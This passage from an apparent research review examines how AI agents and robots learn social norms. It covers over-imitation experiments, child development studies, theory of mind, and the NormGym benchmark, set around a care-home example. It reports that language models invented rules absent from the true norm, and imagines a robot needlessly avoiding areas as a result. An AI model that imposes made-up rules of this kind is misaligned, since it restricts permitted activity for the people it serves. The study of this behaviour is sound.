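The separate test of the theory-of-mind component used Qwen3 8B. Across the six norms, the component reached 20.0%, far above the 2.1% for Infer + Edit. Adding estimates of what the other agents thought about the newcomer raised the figure to 21.1%, adding confidence ratings raised it to 20.9%, and adding both raised it to 20.5%.

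These results are weak evidence that reasoning about beliefs helps. The standard error for the 20.0% was 14.8 percentage points because the component did much better on some norms than on others, and each norm had only one run per condition. The component made five model calls per update, compared with one for Infer + Edit. Its prompt included a suggestion to look for symbols and other small features, which the simpler component's prompt did not. On the other hand, its prompt also included an instruction to ignore differences in length, although one of the six norms was to write fewer than 30 words.

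### Copying quirks along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer had to learn the norm without copying the quirks. The components that followed the norm more often also copied the quirks more often, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The contrastive and theory-of-mind components, which take refusals into account, copied the quirks somewhat less.

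In one run, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The theory-of-mind component identified it, but its description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". In another run, the norm was to include a star. The contrastive component described the norm as including "velmish" and didn't mention the star. Components that described the true norm more accurately didn't generally copy fewer quirks.

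The comparison between copying and compliance is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers counted an interaction as over-imitation if the newcomer copied any of the quirks. A newcomer that copied each of three quirks half the time, independently, would copy at least one in about 88% of interactions. Direct Edit was also following an instruction in its prompt to match the patterns in the others' messages.

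The theory-of-mind component was limited in a different way, because it received the other agents' responses without labels showing who had written them. This made it hard to attribute a quirk to one agent, though the component could still have detected that some of the responses lacked the quirk.

Refusals also help only if the newcomer varies its behaviour. If every message with a lightning symbol also includes a star, an accepted message is equally good evidence for both. The newcomer has to leave out the star and see whether the others still answer. Wynn and colleagues call for systems that can similarly infer whether the group would have punished a response that lacked a particular feature.

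They also tested whether the models would be more selective if copying a quirk had a downside. They limited the newcomer's responses to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its component about the limit, and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet before answering. Both accuracy and compliance with the norm fell steeply with nearly all the components and models. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models, both fell by more than 50%.

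Wynn and colleagues infer from these drops that the models kept copying the quirks and ran out of words. This is plausible, since the biggest drops came from the components and models that had copied the most before. But the sonnets and long lists also added a lot of irrelevant text to the discussions, which may have made the norm harder to find.

### How selectively children copy

Children also copy actions that serve no practical purpose. In a typical experiment (reviewed in Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018), an adult taps a puzzle box with a stick and then opens its door to get a reward. Children under two often ignore the tapping, which clearly does nothing, but older children copy it and often criticise a puppet that leaves it out.

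Psychologists call this over-imitation even if the child correctly thinks the tapping is part of a convention. Wynn and colleagues use the term only for copying behaviour that no norm requires. A child who copies the tapping may be learning a norm, but a model that copies "velmish" is treating a quirk as one.

Keupp and colleagues argue that children's copying of useless actions depends on how they interpret them. Children copy more when the adult presents the action as a convention ("This is how daxing is done") than as a way to open a box. They also copy more in front of others than in private. In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and other colleagues, the useless action sometimes destroyed a valuable object that belonged to someone else. When it did, children copied it less often and were less critical of others who left it out. Even then, they copied it more when the adult had presented it as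 a convention.

Wynn and colleagues contrast this with their models, which didn't seem to become more selective when copying had a downside. However, the evidence on children is mixed. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, and describes this as consistent with indiscriminate copying. Zhao (2023) found that children given the goal of building a tower put finishing it ahead of collecting marshmallows.

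Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested 89 preschoolers. The children copied a person who had treated someone badly as much as one who had helped, and preferred the helper only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. This suggests that children sometimes copy without much regard for whom they copy.

The children's task also differed from the models'. The children didn't have to pick out one enforced behaviour from several personal quirks, and destroying someone's property is a different kind of consequence from running out of words. Keupp's results show that young children can adjust their copying to the situation, but not that they would have passed Wynn's test.

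Copying too much can also be a sensible way to start. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes copying unselectively as a quick way to learn conventions and rituals whose purpose isn't obvious. A robot that knocks three times because one carer does wastes a second at each door. But a robot would be much less useful if it assumed that anything its colleagues never do is forbidden.

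### What a text experiment can show about robots

The newcomer's task was easier in several ways than a care-home robot's would be. The newcomer had to learn only one norm at a time, the other agents already followed that norm, and they refused to answer whenever the newcomer broke it. People in a care home react less clearly and less consistently. Models that confuse norms with quirks under these easier conditions will probably confuse them in a care home too.

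In other ways, the robot would have an advantage. It could watch dozens of people, while the newcomer had only two agents to watch. One carer's habit stands out more when eleven others don't share it. The robot could also connect the rule about knocking with privacy, whereas the norms in the experiment had no purpose that the newcomer could work out. The detailed component results came from three models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, so a larger model might do better.

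The experiment also provides little evidence about prohibitions. Most of its norms required something to appear in the text, and the few that banned words supplied replacements. It therefore didn't test whether a model can learn a rule like the one against discussing Ruth's illness, which people follow by saying nothing.

A robot could also test its guesses. Suppose one carer always hums while serving tea, and the robot has started playing a tune when it serves. It puts the probability that music is a norm at 0.5. It then serves tea in silence on three afternoons, and nobody objects. If music were a norm and people objected to 60% of violations, the probability of three afternoons without an objection would be 0.4³ = 0.064. The robot therefore lowers its probability that music is a norm from 0.5 to about 0.06, and it can stop playing the tune.

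Malle and colleagues don't want robots to learn what is appropriate by trial and error among people, but a robot that tried serving tea without music would do little harm.

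## Whether following norms requires a theory of mind

A robot that serves tea in silence to see whether anyone objects is testing what the residents expect. It could do this without any concept of an expectation, because it only has to detect objections. Researchers disagree about how much an agent must understand about other minds to follow a norm. Some think people need norms before they can understand minds.

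### Norms as beliefs about what others expect

One argument that norms require a theory of mind starts from Malle and colleagues' definition, in which representing a norm includes knowing that others demand compliance. If a demand is a state of mind, an agent that can't represent states of mind can't represent a norm.

Following a norm requires more on Bicchieri's account, because a normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, such as a carer's belief that her colleagues think she ought to knock. A robot that knocks because of a stored rule would behave as she does until those expectations changed, but it would then keep knocking even if she stopped.

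However, people also express their demands through behaviour. They frown, complain or say "you should have knocked", and a robot can predict these reactions without attributing beliefs to anyone. The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game learned what their group punished from a record of zaps, and they had no built-in way to represent each other's beliefs. Such agents lack a norm representation in Malle's sense, but they would not necessarily behave badly. They would go wrong mainly when people's reactions didn't reflect what they expected of the robot. During a staff shortage, for example, the carers might be too busy to object to anything, although they still expect the robot to knock.

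Children may follow a norm before they understand that other people expect them to. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes a child who first shares toys because sharing makes other people smile. Later she realises that people expect sharing in some contexts, and that their smiles and reprimands depend on this expectation.

According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, people sometimes learn a rule by inferring what others believe the rule is and whether they think it should be followed. The paper argues that young children are unlikely to learn this way, because their ability to attribute beliefs is absent or fragile. Yet Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) report that even very young children follow conventional norms, understand that these apply only in certain contexts, and enforce them on third parties. This is good evidence that an agent can acquire some norms without reasoning about beliefs.

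Children still need some understanding of other people to do this. In *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Voiklis and Malle arrange the skills involved in a rough hierarchy, from fast, early-developing ones such as recognising faces to more complex ones. In one of their examples, somebody scowls at a person who asks a new acquaintance too many private questions. An onlooker can learn a norm of privacy by recognising the scowl and connecting it with the questions. Inferring a norm from what people give up, as with the queue for ice cream, requires more understanding, because the observer has to estimate what they wanted.

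Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a theory of mind. If recognising goals and emotions is enough, a newcomer could learn few norms without a theory of mind. If a theory of mind requires attributing beliefs, young children learn norms without one. A robot can follow many norms without either ability if its designers write the norms for it, as SONAR's designers did.

### Children who predict from rules

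Clément, Bernard and Kaufmann (2011), in *Social cognition is not reducible to theory of mind*, looked for an ability to reason about rules that is separate from theory of mind. They tested three- and four-year-olds with several versions of the classic false-belief story, some with a rule or a regularity. Three-year-olds usually fail this test, but they did significantly better when the story about a moved object contained a rule. In a second study, three-year-olds inferred a rule from a social situation and used it to predict what a character would do.

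Suppose the rule in Jill's house is that toys go in the drawer. A child who knows this can predict, without considering what Jill believes, that she will look in the drawer even though someone has moved her toy to the cupboard. But the rule might also help the child work out Jill's belief ("she'll think it's where it belongs"), or make the drawer easier to remember. A correct prediction doesn't show which of these happened. Clément and colleagues conclude only that reasoning about rules "might not necessarily involve mind reading".

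Their argument also assumes that three-year-olds don't yet understand false beliefs. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts cast doubt on this in 2013 with a simpler task, in which children acted out the end of the story. Three-year-olds seemed to pass it. *Reliability and generalizability of an acted-out false belief task in 3-year-olds* repeated the task in two laboratories with 72 children of that age. When the character had a false belief, the children performed at chance, so the assumption looks safer than it did in 2013.

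*Rules Trump Desires in Preschoolers' Predictions of Group Behavior* tested how children aged three to five predict behavior when a rule conflicts with a desire. The children saw classroom scenes in which either one character or three wanted to do something that a rule forbade. Their predictions were at chance for a single character, but for the group of three they predicted that everyone would follow the rule. Because each scene also included four characters who followed the rule, a second experiment used seven potential rule-breakers, so that they outnumbered the rule-followers. The children still predicted that the group would follow the rule.

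These children were probably too optimistic about their classmates, but a robot could use the same shortcut. If the manager calls for a minute's silence in the lounge, the robot can use one stored norm to predict what a dozen residents will do, without modelling each resident's mind. The shortcut is less reliable for one person with a strong wish to do something else. When asked about a single character, the children answered at chance, which suggests that children don't simply ignore desires in favour of rules.

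That result fits the view in *Including Deontic Reasoning as Fundamental to Theory of Mind* (2008), which replies to the idea of two separate abilities. The paper argues that theory of mind research has wrongly portrayed behaviour as purely self-directed. It holds that children develop early the ability to reason about beliefs and desires, and about obligations and permissions, and that their understanding of people always involves both kinds of reasoning.

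In *Wired for Society*, Kaufmann and Clément (2014) defend the separation of norm-following from theory of mind. They propose that people have a "naïve sociology", a set of early expectations about social relationships that doesn't depend on reading minds. Their evidence includes an experiment in which 15-month-olds saw one agent repeatedly push another out of an area, and then expected the same agent to win a contest over something both wanted. But dominance is a poor model for norms, because an infant can expect the stronger agent to get the object without thinking that the agent is allowed to have it.

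People who are better at reading minds are not always stricter about rules, either. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* compared theory of mind with people's willingness to accept harming one person to save five. A better theory of mind went with less support for protecting the one person among children, adolescents and older adults, but with more support among younger adults. These correlations come from dilemmas that few people ever face, but they give designers no reason to expect a robot to follow norms better just because it understands people better.

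### A visitor who doesn't know the rule

A woman visits her uncle at the care home for the first time and sits in Ruth's armchair. The robot's norm system compares what she did with its record that the chair is Ruth's and detects a violation. It would detect the same violation if she had known the chair was Ruth's and sat there anyway. The robot has to infer what she knew to tell whether she broke the norm unknowingly or deliberately.

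In 2014, Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe described how people get from a violation to blame. An observer first notices that something bad has happened and that it violates a norm, and then checks whether a person caused it. The observer next decides whether the person did it intentionally. If so, the observer considers the person's reasons, because a good reason can justify the act. If not, the observer considers whether the person should and could have prevented it. Blame is strongest when the act was intentional and unjustified, and weakest when the person couldn't have prevented what happened.

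The robot has to recognize that the visitor meant to sit down but didn't mean to break a rule. She had no obvious way to learn the rule about the chair, since no notice mentions it and nobody had told her. She would have had less of an excuse if she had walked into the medicine room, because there is a notice beside the door.

The same violation can call for very different responses:

| Who is in Ruth's chair | What the robot has to infer | A suitable response |
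|---|---|---|
| The first-time visitor | She doesn't know the rule and had no way to know it | Tell her, and offer another seat |
| A visitor whom staff told yesterday | He knows the rule and has no good reason to break it | Object, or fetch a carer |
| A resident who feels faint | He knows the rule, but needs to sit down at once | Help him |
| A resident with dementia | He can't remember the rule, however often he hears it | Guide him elsewhere without reproach |
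| Ruth's daughter | Ruth asked her to sit there | None |

Voiklis and Malle argue that different moral judgments need different amounts of mindreading. To judge whether an action is permissible, people mostly compare the type of action with their norms. Judging whether it was wrong depends more on what the person had in mind, and blame draws on all of this information. On this view, a robot that only has to follow norms needs much less of a theory of mind than one that has to respond when other people break them. But intention sometimes affects permissibility too. Their chapter cites evidence that people consider it less permissible to harm someone as a goal than as a side effect.

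A robot could also avoid most of these inferences by assuming that anyone who breaks a norm for the first time does so out of ignorance. It would politely mention that the chair is Ruth's and say nothing more. Voiklis and Malle describe experiments that support such caution. Participants judged how appropriate it was to criticise mild and severe violations more or less harshly. They disapproved of overly harsh criticism of mild violations, but were more tolerant of criticism that was too weak.

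The reminder also helps the robot judge whether the woman knew the rule. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.7 probability that she didn't know it and a 0.3 probability that she knew and didn't care. It expects someone who didn't know to get up with probability 0.9, and someone who didn't care to do so with probability 0.2. If she gets up, the probability that she hadn't known rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or about 0.91. If she stays, it falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 0.23. The robot can give the reminder without this calculation, but it needs something like it to decide what to do next. A polite reminder is the wrong response to the man with dementia, who would hear it several times a day.

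Ignorance also matters when the robot is learning the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner assumes that everybody knows the norms. In the earlier armchair example, the robot assumed that a person would sit down with probability 0.1 if the norm existed and 0.7 if it didn't, so seeing one person sit lowered the norm's probability from about 0.97 to 0.85. But a visitor who doesn't know the norm will behave as if there were none. If there is a 0.7 chance that she doesn't know it, the probability that she sits down even though the norm exists is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52. Seeing her sit then leaves the norm's probability close to 0.97. Without this correction, a robot in a home with many visitors would gradually come to believe that the chair is free for anyone to use.

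### Norms as a help in understanding minds

*Understanding Norms Without a Theory of Mind* (Andrews, 2009) argues that understanding norms comes before having a theory of mind. Andrews defines a theory of mind as the ability to attribute both a belief and a desire to someone as the reason for an action. She thinks people rarely need this to predict each other. They expect others to act as they would themselves, as someone in that role usually acts, as that person has acted before, or in line with that person's character. For example, a diner doesn't need to consider a waiter's beliefs to expect him to take her order.

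These methods fail when someone acts out of character. In Andrews's example, you see a normally calm colleague shouting obscenities at a girl in the street. You have to work out why he is shouting before you can predict how he would react if you approached him. Andrews concludes that the main use of a theory of mind is to explain behaviour, and that people look for explanations when an action seems inappropriate. They must already have some grasp of the norms to recognise it as inappropriate. She adds that the right kind of explanation can also justify the behaviour, which gives people a strong reason to offer one.

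She cites an experiment by Wilson and LaFleur to suggest that thinking about reasons can even make predictions less accurate. College students predicted whether they would be friendly towards another student. Those who first considered their reasons thought the predicted behaviour was more likely, but their predictions were less accurate. The students were predicting their own behaviour, though, so the result may not apply to predictions about other people.

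Andrews's argument is weakest where it moves from explanation to norms. If Ruth, who always drinks tea, suddenly asks for coffee, she breaks no norm, but a carer may still wonder why and guess that Ruth thinks the milk is off. Surprise alone can therefore prompt an explanation in terms of beliefs. Andrews's second argument is that some animal societies appear to have norms, although only humans have shown a theory of mind. The claim about theory of mind has since become doubtful. *Human and nonhuman norms* refers to evidence that some nonhuman primates can attribute beliefs, although nobody knows whether they use this ability to learn norms.

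The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Many combinations of beliefs and desires would explain any one action. In Andrews's example, a boy may go to church to please his mother or to escape hell. Zawidzki argues that people can still understand each other because imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms have already made them think and act alike. He calls this "mindshaping". The philosopher Victoria McGeer adds that people work to keep themselves understandable. If Ruth says she wants the news on and then complains when it starts, the others will expect her to explain herself. Kaufmann and Clément similarly argue, in an article in French, that people couldn't analyse each other's minds at all without a basic system of social inferences.

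Mindshaping explains why mindreading works better within a community than between strangers. Its claim about which ability came first is harder to test, because children learn norms and learn to understand other people over the same years. Whichever came first, a robot that doesn't know the norms will misread what people want.

### How judgments of right and wrong affect judgments of intention

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment that suggests an even closer connection. He approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each of them one of two short stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the second,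 the programme helps the environment, and everything else stays the same.

Eighty-two percent of those who read about harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. His attitude was the same in both stories, so the difference seems to come from whether the side effect was good or bad. Researchers call this the side-effect effect.

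Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. Some think it is a bias, in which people want to blame the chairman and so adjust their view of his intention to fit. Knobe came to think that moral considerations are part of how people understand intention. Guglielmo and Malle replied in 2010 that the wording of the question creates much of the effect. When people could choose among several descriptions, most said the chairman had harmed the environment knowingly, and few chose "intentionally". Voiklis and Malle cite this work as evidence that ordinary people can make such fine distinctions.

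Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo offered an explanation in 2010 that treats the judgments as reasonable. Breaking a norm reveals that someone was willing to break it, whereas following it reveals little about him because most people would do the same. The harmful version is therefore better evidence of what the chairman is like. This fits inverse planning, where an action is informative if other people would have avoided it. It explains why people learn more about the chairman's attitudes from the harmful version, but it doesn't fully explain why they call the harm intentional when he never aimed at it.

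A similar case could arise in the care home. The manager adopts a cheaper rota that makes breakfast late, and says she cares only about the savings. If residents say she made breakfast late on purpose, the robot shouldn't conclude that this was her goal, or it will expect her to resist any change that brings breakfast forward. But it needs to predict that the residents will blame her, so it may have to represent her intention and their view of it separately.

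### One system, two, or two that exchange information

Norms may involve more than what people want and believe, so a designer may need to build more than a theory of mind. The children who predict from rules give some support to this, as does the work a robot would have to do to model everyone present before following a familiar norm. A robot with only a norm system could handle most everyday situations, but it would treat a first-time visitor who doesn't know a norm the same as a visitor who defies it.

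The designer could also build a norm system and a theory of mind as separate parts, with the norm system selecting the robot's actions and the theory of mind predicting what people will do. Engineers could then test and repair each part separately. But such a robot could misinterpret Arthur, an invented resident who walks past Ruth's empty armchair and takes a hard chair. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that he prefers hard or soft chairs, and assumes a 0.9 probability that he would do this if he preferred hard chairs and 0.1 if he preferred soft ones. It would conclude with 90% confidence that he prefers hard chairs, and might then give him one at supper.

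A robot that considers norms and preferences together would be more careful. Suppose it also starts with even odds that a norm protects Ruth's chair. Each of the four combinations then has a starting probability of 0.25, which the robot multiplies by the probability of what it sees. It first sees Arthur take the hard chair in the lounge. Later, in the dining room, where nobody has a chair of their own, it sees him choose a soft one. With invented probabilities for each, the results are:

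| Norm about Ruth's chair | Arthur prefers | Takes the hard chair in the lounge | Takes a soft chair in the dining room | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Soft chairs | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Yes | Hard chairs | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| No | Soft chairs | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| No | Hard chairs | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

After the first observation, the robot assigns a probability of 0.64 to the norm and 0.66 to the man preferring hard chairs. The second observation lowers the probability of that preference to 0.18. The preference is then a less likely explanation for the first observation, so the probability of the norm rises to 0.83, even though Ruth's chair isn't in the dining room.

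Two systems that exchange conclusions can also mislead each other. A robot that suspects a norm against using the lounge after eight may interpret early bedtimes as compliance, then count that compliance as further evidence of the norm. The calculation in the table avoids this because it uses each observation once, for both questions together. But it would quickly become too large with hundreds of norms and dozens of people. Andrews's account suggests that the robot could rely on stored norms while people behave as expected, and do the extra work of reasoning about their beliefs and reasons when someone does something the norms don't predict, such as sitting down in Ruth's chair.

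## Whether a learned norm carries over to new contexts

Suppose builders close the lounge for a month, and the residents spend their afternoons in the dining room instead. The robot has learned that nobody else sits in Ruth's armchair, but the armchair is now in storage. The robot has to recognise that the dining room serves as a lounge between lunch and supper. It also has to work out whether the armchair rule now covers the seat Ruth has chosen by the window. The residents may also adopt new rules there that the robot couldn't have learned anywhere else, such as leaving the end table free for the card players.

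A robot could do one of these things well and another badly. Researchers have mostly studied them separately.

### Recognising the context

Malle and colleagues (2019) say that a context consists of the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. They wrote that recognising the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role, was "currently out of reach" for machines. This is because some relations are visible at a glance but others emerge only over a longer period, and any scene contains too many possible relations to check them all.

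They suggested using the robot in a limited setting, such as a nursing home. Its designers could then list reliable signs of each context it might meet, and the robot would look for those signs instead of examining everything. Chairs in rows and a framed photograph on a table, for example, would suggest a memorial service.

A robot can now use a vision-language model to judge whether the woman by the door is a nurse or a visitor, which removes part of the difficulty, but the model's answers are often wrong. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 60 scenes that robots had filmed while people steered them through crowds. Each scene lasted 2.5 seconds and showed about seven people on average. The researchers put a numbered circle on each person, added a view from above, and wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they were moving, and whether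 and how they were interacting with the robot.

At least five people answered the questions for each scene, and they often disagreed. One of the two scores that Munje and colleagues use accounts for this by dividing the share of people who gave the same answer as the model by the share who gave the most common answer. Suppose four out of five people say that a pedestrian is giving way to the robot. A model that gives the majority answer scores 0.8/0.8 = 1, and one that gives the fifth person's answer scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If people split three to two, the minority answer scores 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the score penalizes a minority answer less when people are more divided.

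Every model tested, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, scored lower than both the most common human answer and a simpler program that followed hand-written rules. In 2025, a designer might therefore still have done better with such a program.

A newer model built for robots did poorly on a different test. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) gave Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0 transcripts of real conversations between people and a storytelling robot in their homes. The model had to classify the robot's behavior as a social error, social competence, or neither. It was right 29.6% of the time, and 31.1% when it also had a still image, while random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The model did poorly partly because it tended to label unremarkable moments as social competence.

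The same model identified social attributes, such as how engaged a person was, with 38.2% accuracy from the transcript alone and 34.2% when an image was added. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller general-purpose model, had scored 26% on errors and 41% on attributes from transcripts. Weiner and Korpan call their results preliminary, and the two models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for robotics. The low scores are still a bad sign for learning norms, because a robot needs to recognize its social mistakes to learn from them.

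Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026) found in *Contextual Observer Grounding* that current models also struggle to locate things from directions that depend on where the speaker is, even when the speaker's viewpoint is explicit. If a carer facing the robot says that the chair on the left is taken, the robot may protect the wrong chair.

None of these tests requires a model to distinguish a memorial service from an ordinary afternoon. Models might do that fairly well, because many of the signs are visible objects. They seem worse at recognising what people are doing with one another, which Malle and colleagues thought was the hardest part. Calling context recognition "out of reach" is now too strong, but a robot that relied on a model to recognise every change of context would make many mistakes.

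### Applying a known norm in a new place

Once the robot has recognised that the dining room is serving as a lounge, it still has to apply the lounge's norms to different furniture. One solution is to state norms in general terms and specify separately what those terms refer to in each place. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, do this with what they call an institution:

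I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

Arts is short for artifacts, the kinds of object involved. Their store institution has one role (buyer), two actions (getting goods and paying) and two artifacts (the goods and the place of payment). It has three norms. The buyer must get the goods, must pay at the place of payment, and must get the goods before paying. A "grounding" then links each general term to something specific:

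| Term in the institution | In the shop | In the factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A robot called Robby | A robot called Forky |
| Get goods | Pick up | Lift |
| Pay | Transfer money | Leave the item |
| Goods | A battery, later a drill | A box |
| Place of payment | The cash register | The hatch of a waste container |

Robby learned by reinforcement in a simulated shop with 13 items, and earned its main reward only when it had satisfied all the norms. When its input described every item in detail (162 numbers), it learned to shop properly in only one of ten attempts. When its input described only the grounded objects in detail (39 numbers), it succeeded in almost all of them. The policy it learned this way referred to "goods" rather than batteries, so Tomic and colleagues could change the grounding from the battery to the drill, and Robby bought the drill without further training.

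They then used the same policy in a simulated factory yard, where Forky had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and take it to the hatch. Forky was half as fast as Robby, the yard was bigger than the shop, and the boxes moved, but Forky still managed the task in most episodes. A robot trained from scratch in the yard achieved nothing significant in four million steps.

The experiment shows that a policy can transfer once somebody has decided which things in the new context correspond to which things in the old one. Tomic and colleagues wrote the norms and chose the groundings themselves. Similarly, a person who told the care-home robot that "Ruth's seat" now means the chair by the dining-room window would have solved the hard part for it. It is also doubtful how much of what transferred was a norm. Robby and Forky both fetch something and take it somewhere, but nobody sells anything in the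 yard, so Forky doesn't deprive anyone of payment if it skips the hatch.

Tomic and colleagues suggest how a robot might fill some of these gaps, though they leave this for future work. If the robot knew that a petrol station is a kind of trading place, it could assume that it has to pay for fuel, even if its description of petrol stations didn't include that norm.

### The point of a norm

A robot might find the right correspondence by itself if it knew what the norm was for. Suppose the others leave the armchair to Ruth because the other seats hurt her back. Her claim carries over to the dining room only if one of the chairs there suits her back. If they leave it because they think a long-standing resident should have a place of her own, the claim carries over to whichever dining room seat she picks.

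Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that a robot has to grasp the spirit of a norm in order to extend it. By "spirit" they mean the unstated assumptions about the norm's purpose and limits that people rely on when circumstances change. In one of their cases, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh paused on the kerb ramp at a crossing, and a wheelchair user who was crossing the road couldn't get past it. Waiting for the light and keeping a distance from people are both reasonable norms for such a robot. But part of the point of these norms is not to obstruct others, least of all someone who has no other way through.

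Their example of a shop clerk who asks a customer to pay at a counter outside would cause trouble for Robby. In a later experiment, Tomic and colleagues added the norm that the buyer must pay before leaving the shop. Paying outside breaks that norm as written, although the shopkeeper would be satisfied. A designer could add an exception for outdoor counters, but Arnold and Scheutz doubt that any list of features would cover every place where people pay. Most such places have a desk, a counter or a scanner, but none of these is essential. They suggest treating a norm as a cluster of overlapping cases with no single feature in common.

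They also argue that a robot can't learn the spirit of a norm from rewards or observed behaviour alone, because neither reveals the reason for it. A robot that learned from watching pedestrians, who don't normally push each other, wouldn't push someone out of the path of a truck. They think human ratings of a robot's choices would help only gradually, and they ask whether 100 or 1,000 rated examples would be enough to teach "wait for your turn". They recommend combining learning from data with common-sense inference.

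This is a strong argument against a system that only links situations to actions. It is weaker against a large language model, whose training data include many explanations of why people queue, pay and knock. Such a model can often state a rule's purpose, but it is less certain to use that purpose at the right moment. Sermanet and colleagues' model, for example, applied a rule about fragile items to a banana. Arnold and Scheutz propose a research direction and don't test a system, so their paper doesn't show how well a 2026 model would do.

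A robot that reasons from a norm's purpose can adapt the norm to new cases, but it may also drop the norm when it shouldn't. Suppose one resident is deaf. A robot that had learned only to knock before entering would knock, walk in and frighten him, whereas one that had learned why people knock would flick the light switch and wait. But the second robot might also conclude that knocking is pointless whenever a resident is asleep, and start entering bedrooms at night. It needs to learn which exceptions the residents accept, as well as what the norm is for.

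Reasoning from a norm's purpose does not help when the norm is arbitrary. If the card players insist that everyone walk clockwise around their table, the robot can learn this only from them.

### Learning a norm that no training data contained

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether models can do this. Their group includes Gillian Hadfield, whose work on normative competence the test puts into practice. A newcomer enters a simulated community on a grid, such as a café, where everyone is subject to a hidden norm. The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms of four kinds:

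| Kind of norm | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step right, then straight away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | People in orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right door |

Nothing physically prevents an agent from breaking the norm. When one does, a red X marks it for one step, where everyone can see it. If ω is 1 when the newcomer breaks the norm and 0 otherwise, its reward at each step is

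R = R_task − 20ω

R_task awards 10 points for each of two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and subtracts small amounts for each step and larger ones for collisions. A single violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café with five to nine other agents controlled by simple planning programs. One of those programs lacks the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. At each step, the model receives a picture and a written description of the scene, chooses a move, and writes down its current guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. It keeps a record of the last ten steps and up to five earlier ones in which it saw sanctions.

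The researchers then test the model using its last statement of the norm, which it can no longer revise. Each norm has three test episodes in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a place with a different layout, such as a library or a bank. In every episode, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so a model can't pass by luck. Joint success means reaching both goals without breaking the norm.

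| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People (best performance on each of 25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

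GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. Models in NormAct, however, often failed to follow a norm even when their instructions stated it. The results may differ because the grid is much simpler to act in than NormAct's simulated rooms, or because the models are different.

Claude Opus 5 did best on access norms (69.4% in the café) and worst on allocation norms (30.3%), which often depend on what other agents have taken or which group they belong to. A rule about who may use which chair, like the one that protects Ruth's chair, is an allocation norm.

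### What carried over to the new layouts

Claude Opus 5 scored only four percentage points lower on the new layouts, a difference of six episodes out of 150. This gives some support to storing norms explicitly, because a statement such as "leave by the right door" applies in a library as well as in a café.

Li and colleagues also trained neural networks that stored no statement of the norm, using only reinforcement learning for a million steps on each norm. The better of the two designs reached 12.7% joint success in the café and 2.0% elsewhere. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of explicit norms, because the networks also had trouble finding their way around new layouts. When the researchers removed all the penalties, the same design reached 98.3% of its goals in the café but only 34.3% on new layouts. With the penalties, it spent over half its time standing still, which avoids violations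 but doesn't bring it closer to its goal.

The language models often added rules that were not part of the norm. Claude Opus 5 frequently listed four or more rules, and 43% of its rules had no basis in the true norm. In one case, it worked out how a queue bends but added rules about which areas to keep out of and how to leave. A robot that did this in a care home would avoid parts of the lounge for no reason and apply the same false rules in the dining room.

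The models may be better than those in Wynn and colleagues' experiment at ignoring irrelevant habits. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six norms but did worse on the other two, which forbade using a door. In one of these cases, it interpreted the pauses as a sign that the others were queueing and giving way. Because the test used only norms the model had already mastered, it doesn't show how the model would do on harder ones.

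### Learning from one's own mistakes

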